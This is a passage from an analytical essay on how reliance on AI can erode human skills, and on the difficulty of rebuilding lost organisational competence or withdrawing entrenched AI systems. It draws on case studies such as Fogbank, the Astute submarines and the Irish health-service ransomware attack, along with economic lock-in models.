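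Autor and colleagues ran such a test with 133 patent lawyers at 11 firms, according to The Signal, a newsletter. After three months, lawyers with access to AI did about a third of a standard deviation better than the others when they all worked without it. Senior lawyers accounted for most of this gain. Among juniors, AI led to more good results but also more poor ones. Perhaps lawyers need to know the basics before they can tell which of the AI's suggestions are worth learning from. Training may also explain part of the gain. According to the trial's public registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, the lawyers would also learn how best to use AI for drafting.

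Testing people without AI shows whether they could replace it if it failed, but is less informative about whether they would notice its mistakes. Tsipursky describes an experiment with 758 management consultants that included a problem the researchers had chosen because AI would get it wrong. Consultants with AI were 19 per cent less likely to solve it than those without. The consultants had not had time to lose any skill, so those with AI must have relied on it when they should have relied on themselves.

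### Why never-skilling is harder to repair

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls deskilling the most visible of the harms it considers and, in principle, the simplest to reverse, because people can resume the practice they gave up. A hospital can also compare an experienced doctor's results with the same doctor's results from five years earlier, but it has no such baseline for someone who has used AI since the first day of training.

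Good results with AI can hide weaker unaided skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles and could ask an AI for help in the middle stage. Those who asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute when they later worked without it, fewer than in the middle stage. Those who never asked solved 3.86, more than in the middle stage. Weaker puzzle-solvers may have been more likely to ask for help, so the gap between the groups may not be due to AI use. Even so, an employer who judged the people who used AI only by their assisted work would have overestimated how well they could work without it.

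Someone who never learned a skill also needs the full training, including the chance to make mistakes. Fan cites a long line of research showing that learning often lasts longer when people struggle with a task, recall the method from memory and correct their errors than when practice goes smoothly.

Suppose a radiology department employs 30 people for 30 years each, with one retiring and one joining every year. If all 30 get rusty at reading scans without AI, they can all practise until they are good again. But if newcomers stop learning the skill, only 20 people who ever had it will be left after ten years, and only five after 25 years. Those five would be close to retirement, and the department's results might not suffer at all while the AI worked.

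None of these studies suggests that AI damages people's ability to learn. A doctor who did not learn to read scans at 28 could still learn at 38, given a few years and a good teacher. Never-skilling in an individual can be repaired, though slowly and at considerable expense. Repair becomes much harder once a whole profession has run short of teachers.

It is not yet clear how common never-skilling is. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a review of five randomised trials with 3,158 patients, found that less experienced doctors detected more adenomas with AI. It identifies how well they perform without AI after training with it as the priority question for future research. Among competitive programmers, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer cohorts practise in ways that suggest AI use, a shift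 that did not come from established users changing their habits. Because the finding is about how they practise, it can't show that AI made them worse programmers.

The evidence on hiring is also indirect. Besides the payroll data on young workers mentioned earlier, Fan cites Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025), who found that junior hiring declined at firms that adopt AI. Junior staff learn much of their tacit knowledge by doing routine tasks that AI can now do, so economists have begun to model the consequences of hiring fewer of them. But firms also cut junior hiring when business is slow or credit is expensive, and a graduate turned away by one firm may learn the same skills at another. To establish that a generation is learning fewer of these skills, researchers would have to test what young workers can do without AI and compare the results with those of earlier cohorts at the same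 age.

Some employers are trying to replace the lost practice. KPMG has built a tax simulator for trainees, and Deloitte has redesigned its training for auditors. When The Signal reviewed such programmes, the only available results measured trainees' satisfaction. No vendor had published evidence that simulated practice made anyone better at the real job.

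## Whether organisations can rebuild competence they have lost

An organisation can lose the ability to do a job even if each of its former staff could relearn their own part of it. Building a submarine takes welders, pipefitters, reactor engineers and inspectors, who must also know what order to work in and whom to ask when a part doesn't fit. Much of this knowledge lies in routines, or settled ways of working together. Nelson and Winter argued in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) that organisations retain routines mainly by carrying them out, so a routine is gradually lost once people stop using it, even if the manual survives. The organisation also needs suppliers who still make the parts, and people experienced enough to teach newcomers.

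Suppose a process has ten steps, each known only by one of ten people. After several years without an order, each person has a 90 per cent chance of still being there and in practice. On average the organisation will have kept nine-tenths of its skills, but it has only about a 35 per cent chance of still being able to perform all ten steps. Economists call this kind of loss organisational forgetting. How bad it is depends on whether anyone inside or outside the organisation can supply the missing steps.

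### An accounting firm without its software

The accountants mentioned earlier, who could no longer do a routine task after their firm removed their software, worked for a Finnish company with nearly 1,000 employees. It kept the books for other businesses, which included recording how their buildings, vehicles and machines lost value. Finnish companies can write off an asset at one rate in their accounts and at another for tax, so someone has to track the difference for years. In 2008 the firm bought a program that did this and filled in the tax forms.

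*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) found that the accountants gradually stopped checking the program's work, although they remained legally responsible for it. When the tax office had questions, one of them pasted in the answers the program suggested. The managers grew complacent too. They made one employee responsible for keeping up with the tax rules and passing them on, but they only encouraged the others to attend outside training and never tested what they knew. The program made so few mistakes that nobody saw a reason to do more.

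In 2015 the managers replaced the old program with a general accounting system because they wanted one system for everything. The new system could not do the task. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) explain in their first report on the case, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, that the accountants could not list the features they needed because they didn't know everything the old program did. The firm left out one essential function because it sounded like a luxury. The employee who had kept up with the rules resigned soon after the switch. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why the balance sheets did not add up.

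The firm called in consultants from the company that had sold it the old program. The consultants traced the missing amounts and produced correct tax reports, which one accountant believed saved the firm from penalties. The accountants needed much longer to regain the skill. They studied tax law, asked colleagues in other departments, and worked backwards from the old program's forms and client records. The firm held workshops, made outside training compulsory and had its staff write manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, the accountants' skills were clearly improving, but the researchers do not say that those skills had fully recovered.

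Neither paper estimates the cost of the recovery. The firm had to pay for consultants and training, and one accountant who had previously done this work alongside other duties now spent most of her time on it. The evidence comes from interviews, and only three of the interviewees for the first report had used both systems. Nobody tested the accountants' skills before or after. One of them had joined at about the time the old program arrived and had never learned to do the task by hand, so the firm was remedying never-skilling as well as the loss of skills.

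This was a fairly easy case. Although the tax rules gave little practical guidance, the director and the team leader had both done the work by hand, and the software company was still in business. But the firm had become dependent on that company, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out that such dependence gives a supplier more bargaining power. An organisation that loses skills can therefore lose bargaining power, as workers can when they lose theirs.

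### Forgetting on an aircraft production line

Aircraft manufacturers usually need less labour for each aircraft as they build more of them. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, studied a case in which this went into reverse. Lockheed built 250 of its L-1011 TriStar airliners between the early 1970s and 1984. Orders collapsed in the middle of that period, and when production picked up again, each aircraft took more labour than the company's earlier experience would have predicted. Benkard estimated that Lockheed was losing about 4 per cent of its accumulated experience every month, or 39 per cent a year:

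next month's experience = 0.96 × this month's experience + aircraft built this month

A factory that builds four aircraft a month will settle at an experience level of 100. If it builds only one a month for two years, its experience falls to about 53. The traditional rule of thumb for aircraft is that each doubling of experience cuts labour by 20 per cent, so the factory will then need about 23 per cent more labour per aircraft. When it returns to four a month, it regains half of the lost experience in 17 months. After two years at that rate, it still needs about 6 per cent more labour per aircraft than before the slump.

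In Benkard's model, the company relearns what it has forgotten by building aircraft, without outside help, and the work takes extra hours. Lockheed lost a lot of money on the TriStar and then stopped making airliners, though forgetting was only one of its problems.

The estimate is disputed. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes a study by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, the last two of whom had analysed production costs at Lockheed's rival McDonnell Douglas. They found that costs at both companies rose only slightly around strikes, and that the increases soon disappeared. They also built a model that included strikes, shortages of parts, and airlines' demands for spares taken from unfinished aircraft. The model explained costs at McDonnell Douglas well without organisational forgetting, and forgetting played a much smaller role in its account of costs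 at Lockheed.

The strikes are a weak test of forgetting, because supervisors and managers kept working on the production line and the strikers came back. Even at Benkard's rate, a three-month strike would erase only about 12 per cent of a factory's experience and raise the labour needed per aircraft by about 4 per cent. Parts shortages are a better objection to Benkard's estimate, although the researchers had no direct data on them for Lockheed and had to use a substitute measure. The true rate of forgetting may be well below 39 per cent a year. It would probably be higher in an organisation that permanently dismissed its experienced people.

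### Making Fogbank again

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. The government stopped making it around 1990. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, needed more of it to refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched warhead. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by Congress's watchdog GAO, NNSA had kept few records of how to make Fogbank, almost all the experts had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained.

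The agency knew this was one of the biggest risks to the project. It planned to open a new plant in March 2005, which would leave two years to relearn the process. Until then it would practise in the pilot plant, and it also considered developing a substitute. But the new plant opened about a year late. The agency stopped work at the pilot plant after 2003 to pay for other weapons, and did less there than planned when it resumed. It dropped the substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again, although its own review of an earlier warhead had warned against this assumption.

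In March 2007 the agency discovered problems with the finished batches. An emergency effort failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to fix the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant ready and its technicians in practice during the delay.

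TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* recounts an explanation that Los Alamos, one of the weapons laboratories, published in 2009. Engineers had reconstructed the process from old records, and the new plant produced a purer material than the original. But the warhead needed one of the missing impurities, so the engineers had to change the process to put it back. The people who first made Fogbank may never have known that the impurity mattered, in which case no record could have mentioned it.

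In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency said that it had never lost the recipe, but had needed to build a new production line without most of the people who had built the first one. It solved the problems with help from other parts of the weapons complex and from private companies. The Center also argued that the audit showed bad management rather than a lack of expertise.

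Bad management probably explains most of the delay, since the warhead was delayed by about as long as the plant was. But the agency had always expected to spend two years relearning the process, and production did not succeed until the spring of 2008, eight years after the agency decided to start again. It would have needed much less time if the old plant and its staff had still been there.

### Britain's Astute submarines

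Britain builds its nuclear submarines at a single yard, in Barrow-in-Furness. The yard launched its last Vanguard-class submarine in 1998 and began building the next class, the Astutes, in 2001. The gap in design work was longer, because the yard had done most of the Vanguard design in the 1980s. The yard also shed much of its workforce during the 1990s, while the Ministry of Defence cut its own team of submarine engineers and gave the contractor more responsibility for the design. *Learning from Experience*, a RAND study (Schank et al., 2011), concluded that the ministry and the yard had both lost expertise that the project needed.

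The gap became obvious when the yard tried to turn the concept into detailed drawings. The yard was using new three-dimensional design software and had too few people who knew both the software and submarines. By 2003 the programme was years late. The ministry and the contractor, BAE Systems, renegotiated their agreement, and the ministry added about £430 million and the company about £250 million.

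The ministry also brought in Electric Boat, which builds nuclear submarines for the US Navy. Its engineers helped to finish the detailed design, and some of its experienced managers went to work at Barrow. HMS Astute joined the fleet in 2010, seven years after the Americans arrived. In 2009 the National Audit Office reported that Astute was 57 months late and that the first three submarines were £1.35 billion over budget. The gap in building was only partly to blame, because the original schedule and price had been too optimistic, and later submarines in the class also ran late.

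Electric Boat could help partly because the United States had paid to keep it in practice. In 1993 the Pentagon decided to build a third Seawolf-class submarine, largely so that the company would not have to stop work before the next class was ready. Critics at home could reasonably call this a waste, since the Cold War had ended and the Navy had little need for the submarine, but it preserved expertise that helped Britain ten years later.

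### Knowledge that the records leave out

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) give the best-known explanation of why records are not enough to rebuild lost competence. American weapons designers told them that, even with the physics and the computer programs, the work required a great deal of judgement, such as knowing which simplifications in a simulation were safe. New designers learned this from experienced colleagues as well as from tests.

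The Soviet Union and Britain took longer to build the bomb than the United States had, which suggests that written knowledge was not enough and that each had to work out much of the process again. The United States took about three years from 1942. The Soviet Union took four years from 1945, even though spies had given it a detailed description of the American bomb. Britain took more than five years from 1947, even though some of its scientists had worked on the American project. The comparison is imperfect because both countries had less money and industry to spare after the war.

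MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that nuclear weapons could, in a sense, be "uninvented". If governments stopped designing them and the last experienced designers died, people could not simply look up how to make one and would have to invent them again. The second attempt might well be quicker because everyone would know that it could succeed. The loss would be irreversible only in the weaker sense of being slow and expensive to undo.

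The four cases fit this account reasonably well. The accountants could not relearn their task from tax law alone and had to work through example cases and the old program's reports. The engineers who rebuilt Fogbank production had no one who remembered the work, and the documents they had misled them. Barrow mostly lacked knowledge of how to organise thousands of people and parts, and got it from managers who had recently done the same job elsewhere. The American weapons laboratories now treat staying competent without nuclear tests as a job in itself. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes a division whose work includes preserving knowledge about weapons and teaching it to new staff.

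### How America trained its wartime shipbuilders

Organisations can sometimes build competence very quickly. In 1940 a British delegation went to the United States to order cargo ships and brought plans from a shipbuilder in Sunderland. American engineers adapted the design into the Liberty ship. The first took 244 days to build, but the average fell to about 42 days later in the war. American yards built more than 2,700 by 1945, and most of the workers had never built a ship before.

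The yards divided the work into narrow jobs that a beginner could learn in weeks, rather than training all these people as traditional shipwrights. They also replaced riveting with welding and assembled large sections before moving them to the slipway. The government's Training Within Industry programme taught supervisors how to teach others. Each course took ten hours, and about 1.75 million people had completed one by the end of the war.

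The country already had working shipyards, experienced foremen, a huge steel industry and a proven design from abroad. The government would buy every ship the yards could finish, so the yards readily hired and trained workers. But quality suffered. Many hulls cracked and a few ships broke in two, partly because the steel became brittle in cold water.

A country that had lost its tax inspectors or radiographers might be able to copy much of this. It could split the work into simpler tasks, teach the most urgent ones first and accept more mistakes for a while. This would be much harder for work that depends on one person's judgement of a whole case, such as difficult surgery. In either case, someone would have to know the job well enough to divide it up.

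### Slow rescues from outside

Silicon Valley Bank's depositors tried to withdraw their money on a Thursday and had access to all of it by the following Monday. None of the organisations above recovered nearly as quickly. Outsiders could sometimes do the urgent part of the work quickly, as when the consultants corrected the accounting firm's tax reports, and that help resembles an emergency loan. But the firm's own accountants still took years to learn the task. A consultant can also correct only one firm's reports at a time, whereas a central bank can lend to every bank at once.

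These organisations also had time, which a power grid or an intensive care unit would not have. The US Navy kept its old warheads in service and replaced their ageing parts while it waited for the refurbished ones. Britain kept older submarines at sea. The tax agency asked questions before it imposed penalties.

The warning signs were also poor. A bank run is visible within hours, but the accounting firm discovered its loss of competence only months after giving up the program, and by then its best-informed employee had left. NNSA knew in advance that it had lost expertise, but it did not find out until the final batches that its Fogbank was unusable.

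Outside help mattered in three of the four cases. The software company understood the accounts, the weapons agency could call on other laboratories and private firms, and Britain had an ally that was still building submarines. Lockheed is the exception, but its production line never stopped completely, so it could relearn from its own work. In finance, a rescuer should be outside the group in trouble, and the same condition seems to apply to competence.

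### If every organisation forgets together

AI could leave organisations without outside help to rebuild lost skills. Suppose an accounting firm that loses a skill needs a consultant for six months to get its accounts in order. One such firm could get help immediately, but if 100 firms lose the same skill at once and there are five consultants, the last firms will wait almost ten years. The consultants could train others, but that would leave some firms without help in the meantime. If the consultants had also been relying on the same AI, there might be nobody able to help.

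A country that loses a skill could come to depend on a rival, roughly as the accounting firm depended on its software supplier. Britain could turn to the United States for help with its submarines because American engineers were in practice and the two governments were close allies. An ally whose own engineers had stopped designing submarines without AI would have nobody to send. The country needing help might then have to ask a rival that still had the engineers, and the rival might refuse or demand a high price.

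Firms and countries are unlikely to lose every skill at once, because they adopt AI at different speeds, some professions have strict rules about practice, and retired experts can come back for some years. The danger is greatest where a few AI suppliers serve a whole industry and competition pushes everyone to adopt quickly. Keeping at least one competent organisation for each critical task, preferably in more than one country, would therefore be useful. The third Seawolf suggests that this can work but can be very expensive.

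An organisation might recover some of what its people had forgotten from the AI itself. The Finnish accountants learned a good deal from their old program, whose records they could still open after the firm stopped using it. They could work backwards from its results because its calculations followed written tax rules, and it had a function that displayed its reasoning. An AI system that had learned from millions of examples would probably be harder to work backwards from, although it might be better at answering questions. With either kind of system, the organisation would need to keep access to it and have somebody who could tell whether its explanations were right.

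### Losses that nobody records

All four organisations recovered at least partly, but they are weak evidence of how often organisations recover in general. The accounting firm still existed and still needed the task. NNSA and the Ministry of Defence had governments willing to pay almost any price, and official auditors who recorded what went wrong. A small firm that lost a vital skill might lose its customers and close, and its owners would have little reason to tell researchers why. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found even the Finnish case by accident, while interviewing accountants about automation more generally. They note that companies tend to keep such problems to themselves because the problems make them look incompetent.

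Some failed attempts to rebuild lost competence are recorded. The audit that covers Fogbank also describes a material in the B61 nuclear bomb that NNSA no longer made. The agency spent an extra $11 million trying to develop a substitute and failed. It finished refurbishing the bombs on time only because the military relaxed an old requirement, which let the agency use the original material, and because it could extract that material from other bombs it was taking apart. The Nuclear Weapons Council had also ordered stockpile reductions that cut the number of bombs to refurbish by about two-thirds. According to GAO, each refurbished bomb cost almost twice as much as planned. The agency never regained the ability to make the material, but anyone judging the project only by its deadline would have counted it as a success.

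Older losses can be even harder to trace. Historians still disagree about how the Byzantines made Greek fire, the burning liquid their navy used against enemy ships. They know it existed because writers at the time were impressed by it, but nobody wrote much about the loss of less spectacular techniques.

The published cases probably leave out many of the easiest recoveries as well as many of the complete failures, and nobody knows which group is larger. An office that forgets how to use an old filing system and relearns it in a week, for example, will not attract any researchers.

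Records about AI are no better so far. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, uses the term "capability debris" for the human judgement and expertise that are still missing after an organisation withdraws an AI system. The paper offers no new measurements, and its support for the idea includes the Finnish case. Its two main examples show how little people record about lost judgement. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool that had learned to mark down women's applications, but no public account describes how the tool affected recruiters' judgement. The Dutch tax authority's use of an algorithm to look for benefit fraud is much better documented, because it led to false accusations against about 26,000 families and a parliamentary inquiry. But the evidence Frimpong cites covers the harm to families and the government's response, and does not establish whether officials had become worse at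 judging claims themselves.

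## Whether AI-run systems can be withdrawn once others depend on them

Even an organisation that has kept all its skills may be unable to give up an AI system. Suppose a city's ambulance service uses an AI to choose which crew answers each call. Its dispatchers stay good at the job by practising without the AI every week. But the AI uses the crews so efficiently that the service has closed two ambulance stations, and local hospitals now plan their staffing around the AI's forecasts. If the AI develops a dangerous fault, the dispatchers can take over at once. With two fewer stations, though, ambulances will arrive later than they did before the service used AI, and without the forecasts, hospitals will have too few nurses on some nights.

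Entrenchment means that other people and systems have come to depend on the AI, so switching it off does serious harm. Training more dispatchers would not solve this problem.

### How a choice becomes hard to undo

Economists call it "lock-in" when a choice becomes hard to reverse because so many others have made it. W. Brian Arthur modelled this in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, adopters arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it.

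For example, suppose hospitals are choosing between two AI systems, A and B. Half of them value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value B at 10 and A at 8. Each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a system's value, because more trained staff are available and more software works with it. At first every hospital picks its favourite. But if A happens to get more than 20 hospitals ahead, its lead is worth more than 2, so even hospitals that prefer B choose A. After that A's lead can only grow. If the hospitals choose in random order, one system gets this far ahead after about 440 choices on average, and each is equally likely to win.

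The winner may be the worse technology. B might have become much better than A with the same number of users, but nobody learns whether it would have. Arthur also shows that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not dislodge the winner. When A leads by 100 hospitals, a regulator would have to offer a subsidy worth more than 8 to persuade even a hospital that prefers B to choose it, and more than 28 when A leads by 300. Expectations can make lock-in worse, since a hospital that expects A to win has a reason to choose it early.

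Arthur's adopters choose only once, so the example explains why newcomers choose what others already use but not why existing users stay. Existing users often stay because of what they have built around their choice. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, discusses railway gauge, the distance between the rails. A gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of its connecting lines use the same one. The railway also buys locomotives and builds workshops to fit its gauge, and it would have to alter or replace them to change gauge.

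The same thing can happen with software. Suppose a better AI system would save a hospital $500,000 a year, and the hospital looks five years ahead, so switching is worth $2.5 million. Installing the new system costs $1 million, plus $400,000 to reconnect each other system, such as pharmacy or billing. Switching is worthwhile with three connections, when it costs $2.2 million, but not with four, when it costs $2.6 million. A hospital that adds one connection a year is therefore locked in by the fourth year, even if its doctors are still excellent without AI. Some of the connected systems may also belong to insurers or other hospitals, which would have to pay for changes they didn't ask for.

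Lock-in is easier to undo if everyone switches at the same time. Railways in the American South used a wider gauge than most of the country until 1886, when they moved one rail inward on about 11,500 miles of track in roughly two days. They had spent months preparing, and the new gauge already worked elsewhere. A government that had to withdraw a widely used AI system in a hurry might have neither time to prepare nor a proven replacement.

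### People who defend a system

Politics can also make an AI system hard to withdraw, because people who gain from it will fight to keep it. They often win because, as Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose that each year an AI that assesses benefit claims earns its supplier $50 million, but its errors cost ten million taxpayers $8 each. Withdrawing it would save the public $80 million a year. The supplier would spend up to $50 million a year to prevent this, while few taxpayers would write a letter to save $8.

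American tax-software companies have defended their market in this way. In 2002 they agreed to offer some taxpayers free software, and in return the Internal Revenue Service promised not to offer its own. The promise lasted until 2019.

Users may also oppose a system's withdrawal. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, one of its chatbot models, in August 2025, so many people objected that the company restored it for paying customers within days. The objections only delayed the withdrawal, and OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. A safety regulator trying to withdraw a system might face similar complaints from users, as well as opposition from the supplier and from officials unwilling to admit that buying it was a mistake.

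### When Ireland's hospitals went back to paper

Sudden failures of essential digital systems give some idea of what an emergency withdrawal would be like. On 14 May 2021, criminals encrypted computers belonging to the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health service, and demanded a ransom. According to a briefing by HHS, the US health department, the attack led to a shutdown of all the HSE's IT systems nationwide. Doctors lost access to electronic records and scans, hospitals went back to paper, and staff carried laboratory results to the wards by hand.

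The attack affected more than 80 per cent of the HSE's IT, and 31 of its 54 acute hospitals cancelled services ranging from surgery to radiotherapy, according to The Stack, a technology news site. Staff still had their medical knowledge and kept much of the urgent care going on paper, but paper could not replace everything the computers did. A doctor can write a prescription by hand but can't reproduce a scan that another hospital took last year. Radiotherapy can't really be done manually, because the machines need a treatment plan that a computer has calculated for each patient.

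The HSE and the government refused to pay the ransom. The attackers supplied a working decryption key within a week anyway, according to *Healthcare cyber attacks* (2022), a summary by the law firm BLG. The independent review, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE*, found that recovery still took more than four months. The Irish state auditor's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) puts the recovery time at 130 days, compared with an average of 70 for such incidents.

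As with an emergency loan, somebody could hand over the key immediately, since it only had to be copied. But technicians then had to clean, restore and test systems across about 4,000 sites, and the HSE had no documented plan for recovering from such a widespread attack. The HSE was also lucky to get the key, because only the criminals could supply it.

### Outages in 2024 and 2026

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix most of the machines that had already crashed. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, point out that each one needed manual repair. Technicians typically had to restart the computer in a special mode and delete a file, a simple repair that was slow to repeat on thousands of machines.

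Family doctors in England who lost access to their electronic records used paper notes and handwritten prescriptions. Delta Air Lines, by contrast, cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, far more than its rivals, largely because its system for assigning crews could not catch up with the changes.

A series of outages in November 2026 adds a little evidence about manual fallback. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that officials and companies saw no sign that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

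The most useful case is the FAA failure on 13 November, when a flood of data overwhelmed parts of the agency's ageing communications network and interfered with radio and radar. The FAA stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. Aircraft already in the air landed safely using "well-known procedures", according to the transport secretary, quoted in Associated Press' *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights* (2026).

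Returning to normal took much longer. Lin (2026), in *'Walkie-talkie and paper just doesn’t cut it anymore'*, reports about 17,850 cancellations over three days. Aircraft were in the wrong cities, and ground crews coordinated much of the work by radio and spreadsheet. Javier Vidal, who runs an airport software company, told Lin that these methods are no longer good enough. Vidal has a commercial interest in saying so, and his product would be another system that could fail, but paper probably can't restart a network of that size quickly.

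The manual procedures let controllers stop traffic safely but not keep it moving. This is a good fallback for aviation, because passengers are safe once they are on the ground. A fallback that only stopped work safely would be no use to a hospital whose patients needed treatment that day.

Microsoft's outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026). At a German hotel, it blocked an emailed warning about chlorine, which then poisoned 15 guests, according to Paganini's *The Microsoft Outage Left 15 Hotel Guests Poisoned by Chlorine* (2026). The hotel depended on email for safety, but a manager asked to list its safety equipment might well have left email out. Staff can't switch to a manual procedure if they don't know that anything has failed.

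Customers may find it hard to leave even after a failure like this. Heer (2026), in *The Microsoft Outage Is a Warning for the World*, quotes a Wired article's claim that many organisations build their work around Microsoft simply because they have used Windows for decades. Heer thinks investors barely reacted to the outage because the company is so central.

### Living wills and exit strategies

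Since the 2008 crisis, regulators have tried to make large banks easier to close. The biggest banks in the United States must file resolution plans, or "living wills", explaining how they could go through bankruptcy quickly without bringing down others. A plan identifies the services the economy can't do without, such as payments, and sets out how the bank would keep them running or transfer them. If the Federal Reserve and the FDIC reject a plan and the bank doesn't fix it, the regulators can require more capital, restrict the bank's growth and eventually make it sell businesses. In 2016 they rejected the plans of five of the eight largest banks.

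It is hard to know how well these plans would work for a very large bank. When Credit Suisse was close to collapse in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready, but they evidently thought a buyer was safer and arranged a takeover by its rival UBS, with public guarantees. A buyer may not exist for every AI system that people need to withdraw. Writing a plan can still reveal hidden dependencies, as Mehta hopes shutdown plans for AI systems would.

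The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires something similar of financial firms that rely on outside technology suppliers. For every critical or important function that a supplier supports, the firm needs an exit strategy that would let it leave without disrupting its business. It has to identify alternatives, plan how to move its data and services to another supplier or back in-house, and test the plan. The contract must also provide a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service.

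Both ideas could work well if an AI supplier went bankrupt. An administrator could keep the model running on the same computers for several months while customers moved elsewhere, much as the FDIC's temporary banks took over from failed ones.

They would help much less if the model itself were dangerous. A regulator who learned that a model was recommending the wrong drug doses could not let hospitals keep using it for another six months. Cecchetti and colleagues also mention that a court ruling on copyright or private data could make a model unusable. In either case, customers would have to stop using the model immediately, so they would need an alternative that was already working.

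### When everyone needs the same exit

The report by Cecchetti and colleagues comes from a scientific committee that advises the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system. It treats a lack of substitutes as one of five main sources of such risks. Thousands of companies use AI models from very few suppliers, largely because the models are so expensive to develop. By one estimate in the report, ChatGPT has more than 60 per cent of generative AI subscriptions. The report also warns that changing supplier can be costly, and that people may discover only in a crisis that an important service has no substitute.

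An exit strategy that works for one firm may fail when every firm uses it at once. Suppose one supplier does 60 per cent of all AI work, and its rivals do the other 40 per cent and have room for a tenth more than they do now. If the largest supplier has to stop, its rivals can take on only 4 of the missing 60 percentage points. Even if every customer has a tested plan to move to a rival, more than nine in ten would find it full. The rivals could free up computers by pausing the training of new models, but to take on all the work they would have to handle two and a half times as much as before.

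Customers might not trust the substitutes either. Cecchetti and colleagues cite research in which people quickly abandoned algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. A serious fault in one model could therefore make people suspicious of others, especially those with similar designs or training data.

The report concludes, with some qualifications, that financial regulators can manage these risks by refining their existing tools. It suggests recalibrating banks' capital and liquidity requirements, improving stock-market circuit breakers, and labelling financial products that use AI. AI suppliers could also have to bear some of the losses their systems cause. In a shorter policy note, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues are more cautious, saying that the concentration of suppliers may require fundamental changes beyond current banking rules.

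Most of these options protect firms against financial loss but don't replace the AI. A bank with more capital can survive a month in which it can't assess loans, but its customers still can't borrow. Competition policy, which the report also recommends, is more directly useful because it could give firms more suppliers to move to. But the EU's financial stability authorities can't regulate AI suppliers themselves, and most of those suppliers are based outside the EU.

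DORA partly fills this gap by letting European authorities directly oversee technology suppliers that are critical to finance. In November 2025 they named the first 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. None of the 19 specialised in developing AI models, although banks may use such models through those cloud services.

Supervisors could become dependent on AI too. Cecchetti and colleagues recommend that supervisors develop their own AI infrastructure where possible, so they don't have to rely on the industry's assurances. Their policy note also suggests that authorities might use AI to help manage central bank lending when events move too fast for people to react, in which case the lender of last resort would itself need a fallback.

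### Why AI may be easier to replace than older software

Lock-in may well be weaker for AI than it was for earlier software. Adapting a program written for one company's database to another's can take months, but people give language models many of their instructions in ordinary English, which a rival model can also follow. Several suppliers accept requests in the same format, so a programmer can sometimes change models by editing a few lines of code. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024 and that OpenAI and Google later adopted, makes it easier to connect different models to the same calendar or patient database.

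Competition also helps. Several companies sell capable models, and the price of a given level of ability has been falling quickly, so customers have a reason to keep comparing suppliers. In the earlier hospital example, if standard interfaces cut the cost of each reconnection from $400,000 to $100,000, switching would be worthwhile with up to 14 connected systems rather than three. If a cheaper rival also doubled the annual saving to $1 million, it would be worthwhile with up to 39. A hospital that switched regularly would also learn which connections break during a switch before an emergency forced it to make one.

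Governments can also reduce the cost of leaving. From January 2027, for example, the EU's Data Act generally bans cloud suppliers from charging customers to switch. But suppliers have an incentive to add features that are hard to take elsewhere, such as an AI agent's memory of a customer's past work.

Two models that accept the same request may also give different answers, so a hospital would have to test a new model before trusting it. If the hospital used AI for 200 tasks and doctors spent ten minutes checking each of 50 cases per task, the checks would take almost 1,700 hours, or about a month for ten doctors working full time. The hospital could test a second supplier's model in advance, but it would have to repeat many of the checks whenever either model changed.

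Easy switching may also make people more dependent on AI in general. A hospital that can change suppliers in a day has less reason to keep paper forms and enough clerks to process them. It would be well prepared for one supplier's bankruptcy, but not for an order to stop using several similar models at once. The ambulance service might be able to install a different AI within hours, but it could need years to reopen its two stations if it had to manage without any AI.

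## Models of a point of no return

Two closed ambulance stations could be reopened, though it might take years. Several researchers have asked whether a profession or a whole society could lose so much capacity to AI that it could never recover. They use mathematical models because nobody has observed such a loss.

Most of these models contain a tipping point, a level beyond which a system's own feedback carries it into a different state. A canoe that leans slightly will right itself, but one that leans too far will roll over even if nobody keeps pushing. Two people can usually turn it upright again. A tipping point is a point of no return only if nobody has the means to reverse the change.

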